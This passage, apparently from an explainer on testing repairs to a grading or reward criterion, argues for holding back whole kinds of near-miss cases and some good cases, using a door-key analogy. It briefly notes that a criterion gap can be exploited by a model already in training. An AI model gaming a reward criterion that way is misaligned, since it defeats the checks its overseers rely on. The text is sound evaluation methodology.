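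Holding back whole kinds of near miss tests a repair better than holding back a random selection. If every case is a door key with one shallow notch, more such keys test only whether the repair covers shallow notches. A key with perfect notches, cut from metal so soft that it bends in the lock, would test something new. Some good cases should also be held back, because a repair can accept every known solution and still reject the next one, as happened with the missing file.

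Keeping a near miss back for testing may leave open a gap that could have been closed, and if the criterion is already rewarding a model in training, the gap may do harm in the meantime. The usual compromise is to test the criterion on the cases first, then use them for repairs and collect new ones. Each case can serve as an independent check only once, because after someone changes the criterion in response to it, the criterion has been built to reject it.
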